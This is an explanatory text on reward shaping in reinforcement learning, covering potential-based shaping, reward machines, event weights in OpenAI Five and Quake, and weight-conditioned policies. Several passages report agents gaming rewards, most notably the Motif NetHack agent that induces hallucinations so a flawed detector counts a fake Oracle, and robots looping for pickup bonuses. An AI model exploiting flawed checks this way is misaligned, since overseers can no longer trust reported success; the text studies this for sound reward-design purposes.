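The theorem of Ng and colleagues applies to Markov decision processes, which are environments where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. For any such environment with reward $R$, and any potential $\Phi$ that depends only on the state, let $F$ be the shaping reward derived from $\Phi$. A policy is optimal for $R + F$ if and only if it is optimal for $R$.

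The proof adds up the payments along one episode. Over three steps they come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)]$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$. What remains is $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For an episode of $N$ steps it gives

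$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In an episode that never ends, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The total return is then the original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. No action can affect $\Phi(s_0)$, because it depends only on the starting state, so subtracting it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. This is also true in a random environment, because the equation holds for every possible episode and therefore for the average. As Klassen points out, the argument covers every policy, not only the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original.

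In Klassen's row of four positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still give the bicycle an extra 3 for each step forward. They also subtract 3 for each step back, so a trip forward and back earns a total reward of -2, the same as without the added reward.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, only changes of the potential form, or multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, are guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal. An ordinary bonus can still be harmless in a particular environment. If the parcel robot cannot push, a plain pickup bonus of 1 makes the loop worth 5.26 and delivery 7.56, so the robot still delivers. But the designer can only know this by working out the returns for that robot and that building.

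A potential difference suits a hint about how to reach a goal, but the theorem also means that it cannot express a preference for one way of reaching it. If the designer wants the robot to carry parcels because pushing scuffs them, the pickup term is supposed to change the best policy, and a potential difference would leave that policy unchanged. This preference needs an ordinary reward or a constraint.

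### Choosing the potential

Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but some help much more than others. Klassen calls the optimal value function $V^*$, the return the best policy would earn from each state, the ideal choice. With $\Phi = V^*$, the best action in any state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew $V^*$ would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate of it.

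The slides give two examples. In a grid where every step costs 1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, the estimate is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. In the other grid, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The estimate there depends on events:

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

Here $n$ is the number of flags collected so far and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. The fraction is roughly the share of the journey that remains, with 0.5 subtracted on the assumption that the agent is on average halfway to its next target. If $t$ is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. Because this grid has no discounting, the agent receives an extra reward of 8 for each flag and no extra penalty for the steps in between.

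### When episodes stop

The proof relied on the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinking to zero, but most training uses episodes of finite length, where the term can remain. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows the harm with an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Starting from a state with potential 0, the agent gets $100 + 10\gamma$ for reaching the first and $1000\gamma$ for reaching the second, so it prefers the second whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

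Grześ had earlier proposed setting the final shaping reward to zero. He found that this does not solve the problem, because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier. Treating the potential of the last state as zero when computing the final shaping reward does solve it, because this cancels all the potential that the agent has built up.

The final potential must also be zero when a time limit stops the episode. Suppose the parcel robot has a potential of 12 while holding the parcel, and time runs out just after the step on which it could deliver. Delivering is worth 6.56. If the program leaves the final potential at 12, holding on to the parcel is worth $0.9^5 \times 12 = 7.09$, so the robot keeps it. If the program sets the final potential to zero, holding on is worth nothing. Grześ notes that the state can keep its usual potential in episodes that do not stop there.

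In tasks where only the goal earns a reward, setting the final potential to zero gives all episodes that miss the goal the same return, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out. A parcel robot that picks up the parcel and runs out of time gets the same return as one that never finds the parcel. The individual rewards along the way still differ, but an algorithm that compares only whole episodes gets no guidance from them. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* therefore leaves the final potentials as they are and gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. That can be reasonable if the designer checks the resulting policy on the environment reward alone.

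### A different starting estimate

Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. After every step, the algorithm moves the relevant estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One receives the shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with each Q-value higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experiences, both make exactly the same changes to their Q-values. The shaping reward adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first learner's update error. The second learner's error changes by the same amount, because its estimate for the current state is higher by $\Phi(s)$ and its estimate for the next state, which is discounted by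 $\gamma$, is higher by $\Phi(s')$.

The tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. The usual ways of choosing an action depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, so the two learners behave alike. For the parcel robot, a potential of 1 while holding the parcel has the same effect as adding no reward and starting the Q-values 1 higher in every state where the robot holds the parcel.

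So a designer who uses a table can set its starting values instead of changing the reward. Wiewiora suggests that shaping rewards may still be useful for continuous states, where there is no table to fill in. The equivalence also means that a bad potential can slow learning. If the starting values are too low, the time an agent takes to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In environments without randomness, starting values that are too high avoid that exponential search.

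### Four limits on potential-based shaping

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) lists this equivalence as one of four limitations. Another is that the potential can depend only on the state. Some events a designer might name are actions, such as braking hard, and a robot standing still after a hard stop may be in the same state as one standing still after a gentle stop. The designer cannot give the two stops different potentials without adding a record of the braking to the state.

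The other two limitations concern policy gradient methods, which make an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Potential-based shaping does not change the average update in these methods, and it can make individual updates noisier. The shaping terms telescope, so with a final potential of zero they lower the return from step $t$ onwards by $\Phi(s_t)$, whatever the agent does next. Because this amount is the same for every action, its effect on the update averages out to zero. In a finite batch of rollouts it does not average out exactly, so subtracting $\Phi$ reduces the noise if $\Phi$ is close to the true value of each state and adds to it if $\Phi$ is far off.

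These limitations led Gupta and colleagues to have the training process itself learn how much weight to give an ordinary added reward.

Other researchers have extended the potential, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes several of these attempts. One uses potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. Shaping then lowers each learned Q-value by the potential of that state and action, so the guarantee fails unless the agent adds the potential back before choosing an action. Another converts any reward that depends on the current state and action into a potential that also changes over time, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the best policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) allows the potential to depend on any set of variables, including the agent's history, and applies a correction at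 the end of each episode. The 1999 proof covers only a fixed potential over states, so anyone who uses one of these extensions has to check the conditions specific to it.

### Events that depend on what happened before

Many useful events depend on history. A once-only bonus, for example, gives a reward of 2 for the first pickup and nothing for the same pickup afterwards. If the robot's state does not record earlier pickups, the reward is not a function of the state and the action, and the environment is no longer a Markov decision process. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) solves this by keeping the record in a small automaton, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them when events occur.

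A reward machine has five parts: a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of final states, a rule for moving between states when the detectors report events, and a rule for setting the reward. In the main example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine has two non-final states, $u_0$ for "no coffee yet" and $u_1$ for "has coffee".

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
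|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | reaches the coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | steps on a decoration | end | 0 |
| $u_1$ | reaches the office | end | 1 |
| $u_1$ | steps on a decoration | end | 0 |

On any other event, the machine stays where it is and the reward is 0. Reaching the office earns 1 in $u_1$ and nothing in $u_0$, so the reward depends on the past, but only through the machine state. If the policy receives the machine state along with its normal observation, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, and any standard algorithm can train on it.

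The same device can give the parcel robot its pickup bonus only once. The machine starts in a state called "never picked up". The first pickup earns 2 and moves the machine to "picked up before", where later pickups earn nothing. Capping the bonus at three pickups requires four states, one for each number of pickups from zero to three. A finite machine cannot keep an unlimited count, so it could not give a reward equal to the total number of times the robot has visited a room.

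The potential can also depend on the machine state. Bahrpeyma points out that such a potential may appear to change during training but is a fixed function of the enlarged state, so the original theorem applies. Suppose the parcel robot's potential is 0 before the first pickup and 1 from then until delivery. The first pickup adds 0.9 to the reward, and every later step before delivery subtracts 0.1, whether or not the robot is holding the parcel. Dropping the parcel brings no further penalty, and picking it up again earns no bonus.

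Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically. They treat the machine as a small environment in which every event is immediately available, and calculate the value of each machine state. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of $u_1$ is 1 and that of $u_0$ is 0.9. They use the negatives of these values as potentials and set the potential of every final state to 0. The agent then earns an extra 0.09 for each step it waits in $u_0$ and 0.1 for each step in $u_1$. Because all final states must have the same potential, breaking a decoration also earns a large extra reward, 0.9 in $u_0$ or 1.0 in $u_1$.

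The best policy is still to deliver the coffee without breaking a decoration. Waiting in $u_0$ forever earns $0.09/(1 - 0.9) = 0.9$, the same as breaking a decoration straight away, and delivering the coffee earns 0.9 plus the discounted reward of 1. But breaking a decoration gives the 0.9 all at once, while waiting gives it in ten or more small rewards. Early in training, the agent has not yet learned what those small rewards add up to.

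In experiments, this shaping improved ordinary Q-learning in two grid worlds, the office and a crafting game. In a third environment, with continuous positions and speeds, the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. When agents learned ten such tasks together, shaping lowered the performance of every method that Toro Icarte and colleagues tried.

A reward machine can speed up learning without any added reward. Suppose the agent reaches the office before it has any coffee. The program has the machine's rules, so it can compute what would have happened had the machine been in $u_1$ and add that imagined experience to the training data. The agent then learns the way to the office before it has found the coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these counterfactual experiences, and agents that used them learned better than the standard baseline in all the experiments. In one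 test, a simulated running robot received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With counterfactual experiences it learned to complete nine laps on average, while the standard algorithm was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

They also tested a method that gives a separate bonus for each change of machine state. It trains one small policy to get the coffee and another to reach the office. It often learned faster at first but then settled on worse behaviour. The coffee policy goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if one further away would make the whole trip shorter. The running robot reached each turning point at full speed, overshot it and completed only about six laps. None of these bonuses could be collected in a loop. Each small policy was optimised only for its own bonus, regardless of what came next.

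### The best policy and the policy that training finds

The theorem does not cover the policy a training run has found when it stops. Bahrpeyma observes that theoretical results are clear on whether shaping preserves the best policy but limited on whether it makes the task easier to learn.

A potential that is too large can distort behaviour while the robot is still learning. If the parcel robot has $\Phi = 20$ while it holds the parcel, picking it up gives a reward of 18, each step of holding it gives $-2$, and delivering it gives $10 - 20 = -10$. Delivery is still the right choice for a robot standing next to the recipient, because holding the parcel forever gives a discounted total of $-2/(1 - 0.9) = -20$. But the total for holding it over the next five steps is only $-8.2$, so a robot whose estimates so far reflect only the next few steps will keep the parcel.

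Wiewiora's equivalence explains the same delay in another way. The potential has the same effect as starting the Q-values for holding the parcel at 20, although even an immediate delivery is worth only 10. Suppose the robot has tried delivering once and corrected that estimate to 10. Its estimate for continuing to hold the parcel falls by a tenth with each full round of updates, from 20 to 18, then to 16.2. It takes seven rounds to drop below 10, and many more with the small learning rates normally used in training. If training stops before then, the robot is still holding the parcel, even though delivering it was always the best policy.

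## Setting each weight against the environment reward

A potential difference of any size leaves the best policy unchanged, but the size of an ordinary bonus can change it. The parcel robot did best to deliver the parcel when every pickup earned a bonus of 1, but with a bonus of 2 it did best to drop and lift the parcel forever. A short calculation gives the bonus at which the best policy changes.

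### The largest safe pickup bonus

Let $w$ be the bonus for each pickup and $D$ the value of delivery discounted to the moment of pickup. Delivery earns 10 four steps after pickup, so $D = 10\gamma^4$, which is 6.56 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

A robot that has just picked up the parcel can deliver it straight away, for a return of $w + D$. It can also drop the parcel, pick it up again two steps after the first pickup and then deliver, for a return of $w + \gamma^2(w + D)$. The detour is worth more when

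$$\gamma^2 w > (1 - \gamma^2)\,D, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad w > \frac{(1 - \gamma^2)\,D}{\gamma^2}$$

The left side of the first inequality is the value of the second bonus, and the right side is what the robot loses by delivering two steps later. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the limit is $0.19 \times 6.56 / 0.81 = 1.54$. Above this limit, a detour is worthwhile. The robot faces the same choice after every pickup, so it keeps taking detours and never delivers.

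The limit also depends on the size of the building. If the recipient is 20 steps away instead of four, $D$ falls to 1.22 and the limit to 0.29, so a bonus that is harmless in a small building can cause a loop in a large one.

The limit also depends on the robot's skill. Suppose a half-trained robot completes one delivery in five and earns nothing for the other attempts. An attempt is then worth only 1.31, and the limit is 0.31. A bonus of 1 is safe for a fully trained robot but could trap this one in a loop before it learns to deliver reliably.

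The comparisons so far are between looping and carrying. If the robot can also push the parcel, any bonus above 0.73 (7.29 − 6.56) makes carrying better than pushing. The designer can ignore this limit if it doesn't matter how the parcel travels, but not if the goal is the fastest delivery.

### Why a longer horizon lowers the limit

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of delivery rises to $D = 9.61$, but the limit falls to 0.20. A two-step delay now reduces that value by about 2%, compared with 19% before, so a much smaller bonus makes up for it. With no discounting, the delay doesn't reduce the value at all, so any positive bonus makes it worthwhile for the robot to loop for as long as there is still time to deliver.

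The horizon, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still count. When $H$ is long compared with both the loop and the trip to the recipient, the limit is approximately

$$w_{\max} \approx R\,\frac{L}{H}$$

where $R$ is the environment reward and $L$ the number of steps in the loop. About $H/L$ loops fit within the horizon, and together their bonuses must be worth less than the task.

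| Discount factor | Horizon in steps | $D$ | Largest safe bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.56 | 1.54 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.61 | 0.20 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 9.88 | 0.060 |
| 0.9993 | 1,429 | 9.97 | 0.014 |

The Pokémon Red agent used 0.997, and 0.9993 is one of the values that OpenAI used for the game Dota 2.

Shortening the horizon does not always help, because it also reduces the value of the delivery. With the recipient 20 steps away, the limit reaches its maximum of 0.39 at a discount factor of about 0.95, so no discount factor makes a bonus of 0.5 safe in that building.

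### Frequency counts as much as weight

The same comparison works for any event. Let $N$ be the expected number of times that a policy triggers the event, with later occurrences discounted, and let $G$ be its expected environment return. The event term then adds $wN$ to the total. If policy A does the task and policy B chases the event, training favours B when

$$w\,(N_B - N_A) > G_A - G_B$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, looping forever gives 5.26 discounted pickups, and delivering gives one. Looping is better only if the 4.26 extra pickups are worth more than the delivery, which is worth 6.56, so the limit on the pickup weight is again $6.56 / 4.26 = 1.54$.

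A weight that looks negligible can therefore dominate the total reward. The grid-world agent that walked in circles earned 0.02 for each step forward, which comes to 2 over 100 steps. In Pokémon Red, 400 new map squares earned as much as one story event. When Pleines and colleagues raised the square bonus tenfold, 40 squares matched one event, which helps explain why the agent trained with the larger bonus did little but explore.

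The average count from early rollouts is a poor estimate of $N_B$, because training makes rewarded events more frequent. A better estimate is the largest number of events that any policy could trigger in an episode. This may be one for destroying a particular building, but for a step forward it is the length of the episode. Some training programs also rescale each reward automatically, as is common with language models, so the effective weight differs from the one set in the code.

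### The weights in OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives a full table of event weights for OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at Dota 2. In this video game, two teams of five heroes fight, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes roughly 20,000 decisions in that time.

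The designers rewarded winning and added 20 other terms. They chose the weights at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. The last column below shows how many occurrences of each event would equal or cancel the reward for a win, before the program's later adjustments.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it | Number that equals a win |
|---|---|---|---|
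| Winning the game | 5 | each hero on the team | 1 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | each hero on the team | 0.8 |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | each hero on the team | 2.2 |
| Dying | −1 | the hero | 5 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero | 833 |
| Gaining one experience point | 0.002 | the hero | 2,500 |
| One second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | the hero | 33 |

Destroying a barracks earns more reward than winning. The risk is limited because a destroyed barracks stays destroyed and its loss helps the attackers win. The health term, which has a weight of 2, is also hard to exploit because it counts losses as well as gains. A hero therefore cannot profit as the Pokémon agent did, by being hurt and healed repeatedly. Health is worth more when little of it is left. Falling from full health to half reduces the reward by 0.56, and losing the remaining half reduces it by 1.44.

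When one act triggers several detectors, the designer has to consider the total reward. Killing an enemy hero has a weight of −0.6, and landing the final blow on a minor unit has −0.16, but both acts also bring gold and experience, which have terms of their own. Berner and colleagues judged the combined reward too high and used the negative weights to reduce it, leaving about 0.4 for a final blow.

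In the first of three adjustments, the program subtracts the enemies' average reward from each hero's reward, so gold that both teams collect at the same rate cancels out.

The second adjustment corrects for frequency. Heroes become far more powerful during a game, and one who struggled to kill a single creature early on may later kill many with one stroke. Without a correction, the late game would produce most of the reward and training would neglect the opening. The program therefore multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

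$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes played. The factor is 0.22 after 30 minutes and 0.10 after 45. A barracks destroyed at 30 minutes thus earns 1.3, well below the 5 for a win.

The third adjustment, which Berner and colleagues call team spirit, shares rewards among teammates. If a hero earns $\rho_i$ and the team average is $\bar{\rho}$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

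Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. At $\tau = 0.3$, the first hero receives 0.76 and the others 0.06 each, while at $\tau = 1$ all five receive 0.2. The real aim is team success, which is a reason to use $\tau = 1$, but early in training a hero learns more easily from the results of its own actions. In OpenAI Five, $\tau$ went from 0.3 to 1.0. In a second training run, which took two months, the designers began raising $\tau$ from 0.3 to 0.8 on day 13 and doubling the horizon from 180 to 360 seconds of game time on day 20.

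During training, OpenAI Five's horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds. By the rule of thumb above, that makes the safe weight for a repeatable event 14 times smaller. Yet when Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more often, with diminishing gains up to the longest horizon they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. Perhaps the weights still worked because the largest rewards are for events that a team cannot repeat at will, and because the enemies' gold offsets much of the remaining reward.

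In a small-scale test, Berner and colleagues removed all the event terms and trained an agent only on winning and losing, with a horizon of one hour. The agent learned much more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155, compared with 0 for random play, about 100 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. It played the opening worse than agents with event terms and had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. The event terms therefore mainly sped up learning. Because the test removed them all together, it doesn't show the effect of any single weight.

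### Evolving the weights in capture the flag

A program can adjust the weights according to how often the agents win, instead of a person fixing them by hand. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues did this for a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). Two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

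The designers listed 13 events. The game's own scoring gives 6 points for capturing the flag and 5 when a teammate does. Tagging an opponent earns 2 points if the opponent is carrying the flag and 1 otherwise, and picking up or returning a flag earns 1. The other events earn nothing. Six ordinary tags earn as many points as one capture, so an agent that tags often may have little reason to try to capture the flag.

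Jaderberg and colleagues used these points for comparison agents. For their main agents, they fixed only the signs, positive for events that help the team and negative for events that hurt it, and drew the sizes at random between 0.1 and 10. They trained 30 agents together. From time to time, the program used past matches to estimate which of two agents would win. If one was clearly weaker, it copied the stronger one's network, event weights and training settings. The program then raised or lowered each copied value by 20% with a probability of 5%, and let the agent play 1,000 games before any further change.

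Training thus had two levels. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised each agent's total event reward, while the copying favoured weights that led to wins. The copying could select for wins at the end of a five-minute game, which reinforcement learning could barely take into account. The agents made 15 decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99, so their horizon was about seven seconds. At the start of a game, a reward for the final win had almost no discounted value, and agents trained on wins alone learned nothing.

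The evolved agents became stronger than strong human players, while the best comparison agent with the game's points remained weaker than those players. The evolved agents also had a different memory design, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. A cleaner comparison uses two sets of agents that both trained in a population and had the same simpler network. In a test where two copies of an agent fetched flags without opponents, agents with the game's points scored 14 flags per match and those with evolved weights scored 23.

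The best weights also changed during training, so no fixed set of weights could have matched them throughout. Early on, the agents had a large weight for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled. In the same period, the agents defended their own base more often.

The method takes a lot of compute, since it needs a whole population of agents and each of them played about 450,000 games. Jaderberg and colleagues also describe the selection as greedy. It favours weights that help now and may discard some that would have helped later.

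### When two terms pull in different directions

Terms that work well separately can still need rebalancing when combined. Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, studied a simulated naval version of capture the flag, with one attacking and one defending vessel on a 160 by 80 metre field. They trained only the defender, which earned 100 for tagging the attacker before it took the flag and 50 for tagging it afterwards, and lost 100 for leaving the field.

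They added a reward for being close to the attacker and a penalty for being close to the edge of the field. Against an easy attacker that followed a fixed route, these terms sped up learning with little effect on the final score. Against a harder attacker that dodged the defender, the terms still sped up learning, but the final score fell by about 20%. Doubling the slopes of the terms removed this loss but gave mixed results against the easy attacker.

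Against the hard attacker, the two terms together also did worse than either one alone. Kliem and Dasgupta watched the defender and found that it often left the field while chasing the attacker. With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, they could fix this by making the boundary weight about twice the tag weight. With DQN, another standard algorithm, the boundary weight had to be about eight times the tag weight. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, since the terms started with different slopes in the two setups, but a designer would have had no reason to expect the PPO ratio to work with DQN.

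Another term, meant to save energy, gave the defender 0.5 for each step it stayed still, slightly less for keeping its speed and heading, and a penalty for changing them. Each amount is small compared with the 100 for a tag, but with a discount factor of 0.99, standing still forever has a discounted value of $0.5 / 0.01 = 50$, the same as an immediate tag after the flag has gone. Against the hard attacker, the defender learned to wait almost motionless beside its flag and tag the attacker on the way out.

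The defender's score fell by 50–60%. Kliem and Dasgupta conclude that the term saved energy without significantly reducing performance, which is hard to accept given a loss of that size. They also report that with different energy weights the defender moves more and scores better, but uses more energy. The term reflected a real preference for saving energy, but its weight penalised movement very heavily.

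### Tuning by trial and error

Designers rarely calculate a limit. Instead, they guess weights, train an agent, watch it and adjust. Booth and colleagues studied this habit by running computer experiments and observing people experienced in reinforcement learning as they designed rewards.

The test task was a small grid world with food in one place and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. The participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They typically judged how good each combination was and gave the better ones higher rewards.

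A designer can rank every situation correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour, because a learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time. Suppose the agent receives 1 when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.6 when it is only hungry and 0 when it is both. An agent that travels between food and water might spend 8 of every 20 steps neither hungry nor thirsty, 6 only hungry and 6 both, for a total of $8 + 6 \times 0.6 = 11.6$. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats is always hungry but never thirsty, so it receives more, $20 \times 0.6 = 12$. Booth and colleagues found that judging rewards one step at a time led experts to write rewards that specified the wrong task.

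They also found that people can fit a reward too closely to the algorithm they test it with. In the computer experiments, a reward that worked well with one learning algorithm or choice of training settings could do badly with another, and the observation study gave further evidence of this. For example, a designer who tests the parcel robot with a bonus of 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ sees it deliver, but if a colleague reuses the reward with the same weights at $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot's best policy is to loop.

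### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

Even an added reward that is tiny compared with the environment reward can lead to a bad result. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case in NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game whose levels change with each playthrough.

NetHack describes many events in short messages, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues showed pairs of these messages to the language model Llama 2 and asked which was the better sign of progress. They trained a small network on its choices to give each message a score, and used that score as an added reward. In effect, the weights for thousands of small events came from the language model's choices, which favoured opening doors, finding hidden passages and killing monsters.

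To prevent loops, the program divided the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode. The second appearance earned an eighth of the first reward and the third a twenty-seventh, so the total for a message could never exceed about 1.2 times its first reward. Without this division, the agent got stuck trying to use objects that its controls did not let it use.

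On the ordinary task of maximising the game score, an agent trained only on the added reward scored higher than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The best results came when the two rewards had similar coefficients, about 0.1 each. Raising the coefficient on the score lowered the score the agent achieved, because its behaviour became more like that of an agent with no added reward.

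The surprise came in the Oracle task. The Oracle is a character who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon, and the environment reward is 50 for finding it. With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, on a task where no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched it play, it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

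1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. Find another monster and leave it alone, even if it attacks.
4. Wait until the hallucination makes that monster look like the Oracle.

The success check tested only whether a character that appeared to be the Oracle was nearby, so it recorded a success and gave the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, also mentions agents that sought out hallucinations in a game to be counted as successful.

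Neither reward led to this behaviour alone. The agent with only the environment reward did not find the trick and made no useful progress on the task. The language-model reward alone produced a cautious player that fought well, gained experience and stayed alive longer. It gave the agent no reason to look for something resembling the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", in which combining rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour produces unacceptable behaviour.

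However, the environment reward was flawed from the beginning, because its detector accepted a hallucinated Oracle. A capable enough agent could have found the same trick without any added reward. The added reward changed which policy training found by teaching the agent to survive for thousands of turns and kill the mold. A run with the environment reward alone looked harmless because that agent was too weak to exploit the flaw.

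A designer would not have found the problem by comparing weights. In this task the environment reward had a coefficient of 10, so finding the Oracle was worth 500. The added reward had a coefficient of 0.1, and a message one standard deviation above average earned about 0.1 the first time it appeared. The agent was pursuing the larger reward, as a designer would want. Lowering the coefficient of the added reward might have removed the trick, but only by making the agent worse at the game.

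Klissarov and colleagues greatly changed the agent's behaviour by rewording the instructions to the language model, without much changing their meaning. The new agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. They also repaired the detector so that it counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating. With this detector and the original instructions, the agent still reached the Oracle in some episodes, though less often than it had appeared to before.

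## Letting users change the weights after training

In the examples so far, the people who trained the agent also chose the weights, so a user who wanted different behaviour would have needed another training run. For example, a parcel robot should hurry when a customer is waiting but drive gently when the parcel contains glasses. A designer can train one policy that takes the weights as input instead of training a separate policy for each preference.

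### How one policy learns many weights

The method has four steps:

1. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random weight for every event term.
2. Throughout the episode, the policy receives these weights along with its normal observation.
3. When an event occurs, the program adds that episode's weight for it to the environment reward.
4. After training, a user sets the weights, and the policy acts as it learned to act under similar ones.

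Training looks for the policy $\pi(a \mid s, w)$ that maximises the average return over all the weights the program might draw:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big(R_t + \sum_{k} w_k\, e_{k,t}\Big)\right]$$

The second step is essential because a policy that does not receive the weights as input has to behave the same way whatever they are. Each event then adds only its average weight times its expected count to the expected return. If the average weight is zero, the event terms average to zero and add only noise to training.

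For example, if only the first pickup earns the bonus $w$, the parcel robot does best to push the parcel when $w$ is below the 0.73 calculated earlier and to carry it when $w$ is above. If the program draws $w$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, carrying is the better method in about 23% of training episodes. A user who later raises $w$ from 0.1 to 0.6 should see no change, but raising it further to 0.8 should make the robot switch from pushing to carrying.

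A higher weight never makes the best policy trigger the event less. Let $G(w)$ be the environment return of the best policy at weight $w$, and $N(w)$ its discounted event count. For a higher weight $w'$, each policy must be at least as good as the other at its own weight:

$$G(w) + w\,N(w) \geq G(w') + w\,N(w')$$
$$G(w') + w'\,N(w') \geq G(w) + w'\,N(w)$$

Adding the two lines gives $(w' - w)\,(N(w') - N(w)) \geq 0$, so the event count stays the same or rises. If $w$ is zero or positive, the first line then shows that the environment return stays the same or falls, so in theory asking for more of a style cannot improve task performance. A trained network only approximates the best policy for each weight, so real results can break this rule.

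### Drivers with different habits

Several self-driving projects train this way in simulation, following an earlier system called Gigaflow. In *TerraZero* (2026), the reward includes terms for reaching the goal, colliding, leaving the road, driving comfortably and keeping to the lane. The program can draw different reward weights for each car at the start of an episode, and the policy receives the weights of the car it is driving as input. *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses the same simulator and method. The surrounding cars run copies of the policy with their own reward weights, so the random draws also produce varied traffic.

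Designers may prefer to set the final weights themselves. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) fixes a single "careful-driver" setting after training. This is a sensible precaution because the reward penalises breaking traffic rules, such as by running a red light, and a passenger in a hurry should not be able to reduce those penalties.

*CounterPlay* (2026) uses adjustable weights to search for a better outcome in a situation that went badly. It returns the simulator to an earlier moment and lets one car try again with different style weights, while the policy stays frozen. Every attempt uses the same random numbers, so differences between attempts reflect the weights rather than chance. Only the style weights change, and the settings that define the task stay fixed, so an attempt cannot succeed merely because the task became easier.

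### Behavior Shaping in Overcooked

McDonald and Gonzalez call their version of the method Behavior Shaping. They drew the weights for their three events (delivering, adding onions and plating) from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One policy controlled both chefs, and each chef had its own weights, so the policy learned to work with partners with varied habits. For comparison, they also trained a standard policy without event weights.

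In the first experiment, 59 people played with both policies in five kitchens. Twice in each kitchen, they played a 45-second round with each policy and then said which partner they preferred. All the weights were 0 and the players saw no controls, so the experiment tested only whether training with varied weights produces a better partner. In four of the five kitchens, people delivered significantly more dishes with the Behavior Shaping policy and usually preferred it.

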